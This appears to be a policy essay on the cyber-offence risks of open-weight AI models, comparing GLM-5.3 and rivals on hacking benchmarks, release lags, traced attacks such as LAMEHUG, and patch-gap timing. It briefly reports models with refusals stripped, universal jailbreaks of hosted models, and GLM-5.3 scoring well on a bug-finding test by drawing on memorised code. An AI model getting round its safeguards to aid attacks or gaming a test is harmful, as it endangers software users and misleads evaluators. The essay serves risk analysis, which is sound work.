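Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, was well behind the best closed models at hacking. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, it earned 21.4 per cent of the available points, compared with 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent while costing about half as much to run.

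GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap about ten weeks later. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai started from the same base model and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Other people with GLM-5.2's weights might have been able to do something similar with enough money and skill. A test of a model on its release day can therefore underestimate what its weights will eventually make possible.

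CAISI, Anthropic, Japan's AI Safety Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, have all examined GLM-5.3.

| Evaluator | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Progress towards an attack on each of 41 known browser flaws, best of three tries | About 9.8 points out of 16 | None on the same terms |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | The same, with one try | 8.34 points out of 16 | Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
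| Anthropic | Share of attempts that produced a complete attack | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Irregular | Attacks with many stages on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |

These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. Anthropic counted only attempts that reached the final stage, so a model that often got halfway would score much better on CAISI's measure than on Anthropic's.

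The number of tries also affects the result. A model with a 12 per cent chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in three tries about 32 per cent of the time. Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70 points is closer to the Japanese score than to CAISI's.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points in the Japanese institute's first test, below GLM-5.2. It never submitted any code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The researchers changed three settings that affected how the model's earlier reasoning was included in later requests, and the score rose to 8.34. They couldn't tell which change had helped most. Attackers can also adjust settings until a downloaded model works, so a low score on one set-up is poor evidence that a model is safe.

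After the correction, GLM-5.3 gained the ability to run arbitrary code in seven of the 41 tasks, or 17 per cent. With so few tasks, that is consistent with Anthropic's 12 per cent. Completing the whole set would have cost about $679 at API prices.

Irregular's scenarios were more like a real intrusion. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 got into protected services, found other routes through the networks and coordinated its work across several machines. The model refused none of the tasks. Its three successes were the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GPT-6 Astra had nine.

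Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of bug-finding. Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. Having memorised the original program can help a model spot a planted change, but not a flaw that was always there.

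None of these tests shows that GLM-5.3 can break into a well-defended organisation. The Japanese researchers ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that a real browser uses to contain an attack. The flaws were also already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included information about some of them.

### Lambert's forecast and October 2026

By early October, people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month. Lambert argued that it was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed, so the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought a leak would have accelerated existing risks rather than created a new level of danger. He also pointed out that events could disprove predictions of unprecedented harm from current open models.

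The Black October disclosures followed within weeks. They included serious flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to develop software, and a vulnerability known as PHP2Shell. The makers of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, reported a security incident on 21 October. At the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert cautions that thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before these models existed, so the Binance case is weak evidence about the effects of AI.

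On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the forecast but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to those who had predicted a disaster. He thought that the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure had not gone down.

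The evidence supports little more than this partial revision. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, often made by the person who wants it repaired. A sharp rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, but it can also mean more danger for everyone who is slow to install the repairs. To count the harm, researchers would need to know how many of the October flaws attackers exploited, what damage resulted, and how much of it would have happened without open-weight models.

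Lambert's original argument had a weakness even before October. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Defenders had almost five months to repair them before GLM-5.3 appeared. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before most of that work was done. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is therefore weak evidence that an April leak would have been harmless.

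### Has anyone traced an attack to open weights?

Yes, but the clearest case involved a fairly weak model that wasn't essential to the attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that had reached government officials by email. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands to collect information about the victim's computer and copy documents. A competent hacker could have written those commands in advance. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28.

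Investigators could identify the model because the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's API. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own computers and sent victims only the finished program, the program might have contained no sign of the model.

Other apparent cases are harder to interpret. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware designed to use OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but researchers at New York University then explained it was their prototype. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked, which would save them the cost of hardware and make the machines' owners look responsible. Nobody appears to have publicly traced any of the October 2026 attacks to an open-weight model.

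Criminals have good reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminal groups to use private models to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. They may not need their own machines. Lambert's podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) mentions two companies that sell API access to models with their refusals removed. These companies could monitor their customers, but a customer who wants privacy can download the same kind of model instead.

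The public record therefore makes hosted models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. If hosts detect 30 per cent of the first group and investigators trace 2 per cent of the second, the record will contain 30 hosted cases and two open-weight ones. These rates are invented to illustrate the bias, which exists because hosts keep records, while most of the evidence about downloaded models is on the attackers' own computers. Police can seize a computer, as they did in the Wisconsin case, but they first have to find the attacker.

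Researchers might instead look for a rise in attacks after a major release. A rise in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because new closed models appeared at about the same time as the open ones and defenders were also searching for flaws. The lack of traced attacks is consistent with anything from almost no added harm to a substantial amount.

### Defending with the same weights

Open weights have also helped defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in after closed models' filters interfered. Analysing an attack with a model requires showing it the attacker's commands and malware, which can trigger filters meant to block requests for help with a new attack. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without asking a host to make an exception.

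Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. One successful investigation is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without strict filters, but it doesn't show how often they do or how many attackers gain from the same weights.

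Defenders could get some of this help without public release. Anthropic already gave chosen defenders access to Mythos Preview, and other hosts could approve security teams in advance for accounts with looser filters. A large software company can arrange that more easily than a small hospital that discovers an intruder at night. If we count only the harm that open weights add beyond hosted access, we should count their benefits the same way, and those are largest for defenders whom hosts don't know or don't trust.

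Open-weight models can also help defenders before an attack. For example, Cisco has released a family of models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities. But defenders benefit only if somebody repairs the flaws these models find, because an attacker needs just one that is still unrepaired.

### Estimating the replacement time

If a developer published the best closed model, T would depend on how far open-weight models lag behind it. Several evaluators have estimated this lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. One used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The other included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

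| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
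| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

Three to seven months is a reasonable range for T, depending on the harm. Open models seem to catch up faster on short, well-defined tasks than on attacks that require a long series of decisions, though AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The lag has also been shrinking. It was six to ten months in AISI's tests of open models released from January to September 2025.

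Mythos Preview allows a more direct estimate. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days later, on 28 August. The two models had nearly the same success rate on Anthropic's test of complete browser attacks. If T is 143 days and it takes 32 days to discover misuse and withdraw a hosted model, as assumed earlier, publishing Mythos would have done about 45 times as much harm as hosting it with tight controls (L = 0.1), or about five times as much as hosting it with leaky ones (L = 0.9). This assumes a constant rate of harm, which favors publication because defenders were least prepared in April.

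These lags overestimate T for a developer whose model is only slightly better than existing open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's by 27 July. In preliminary tests, CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. GLM-5.2 therefore had a replacement after about six weeks. GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 about a month after that.

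### Closed rivals and open replacements

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, attackers could already find closed models that were at least as capable. That didn't make the release harmless, because attackers who run the weights themselves don't have to get past a host's controls or risk losing access, as they would with a closed model.

Suppose a hosted rival of equal ability lets through a share L of harmful use. Publishing a model then adds the remaining share, 1 − L, for each day until an equally unguarded replacement appears:

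added harm = (1 − L) × T.

If T is 41 days, as it roughly was for GLM-5.2, the release adds the equivalent of 37 days of unrestricted use when L is 0.1, but only four when L is 0.9. L depends on which hosted models attackers can reach. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a well-guarded Claude model may not be the right comparison.

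An open-weight replacement ends the older release's added harm more completely. Its refusals are easy to remove and no host can cut off its users, so L is close to 1 for anyone able to run it. But this only holds if the new model is practical for the same attackers. If it is twice as large, a criminal whose hardware can run only the old one gains nothing from it, and the older release can still add harm.

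The calculation also measures only what one release adds. Z.ai could use it to argue that GLM-5.2 mattered for six weeks, and Moonshot that Kimi K3 mattered for a month. But between June and August, the two companies together raised the hacking ability of publicly downloadable models from roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6 to nearly that of Mythos Preview. If both had waited, downloadable models might have reached that level months later.

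### What defenders can do with a delay

Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments and companies should use this buffer to prepare, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly and developers can't keep it scarce for long. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

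For software, much of the preparation is closing the patch gap, the time between a repair becoming visible in public code and users receiving it. During that time, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. ExploitBench tests this skill by giving the model both the flawed program and the patch.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to study the patch gap. In an example Lambert quotes, its researchers built a website with the model that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. An attacker would still need to get people to the site before they updated their browsers.

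Mozilla, which makes Firefox, delivers security fixes quickly by industry standards. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median of 19 days before the fixed version reached users. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Fixes for business software often take many weeks or months to reach users.

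Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights was shorter than that 19-day median. Even if every project had written a repair on the first day and then worked as quickly as Mozilla did in Anthropic's sample, at least half the repairs would have reached users after the weights were public. The hold still helped projects that moved faster, and it gave the others a warning.

A longer delay helps more, but only if people install the repairs. Suppose a repair is ready on the first day and half of the remaining users install it every 60 days. A 14-day delay would protect about 15 per cent of users before release, and a four-month delay would protect about 76 per cent. If users took twice as long to update, the four-month delay would protect only about half. Getting users to install repairs sooner can therefore protect as many people as delaying the release for longer.

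One analysis in Lawfare calls stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models an "unwinnable battle". It urges governments to concentrate on securing their own and private systems, and to expect that anyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This is a strong argument against relying on permanent secrecy, but it is also a reason to value a delay, because the people securing those systems need time and a developer can only give it to them before publishing the weights.

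Software updates can prevent only some of the harm from released models. Once a company repairs a browser flaw, no copy of GLM-5.3 can exploit it on updated machines, but there is no similar fix for a child whose photograph someone has used to generate abusive images. Platforms can remove the images they find, police can prosecute offenders, and governments can ban tools made for the purpose, as Britain proposed in 2025. These measures reduce the harm, but they have to continue for as long as people use models like Stable Diffusion 1.5. Delaying that model's release by a few months would have done little to change this.
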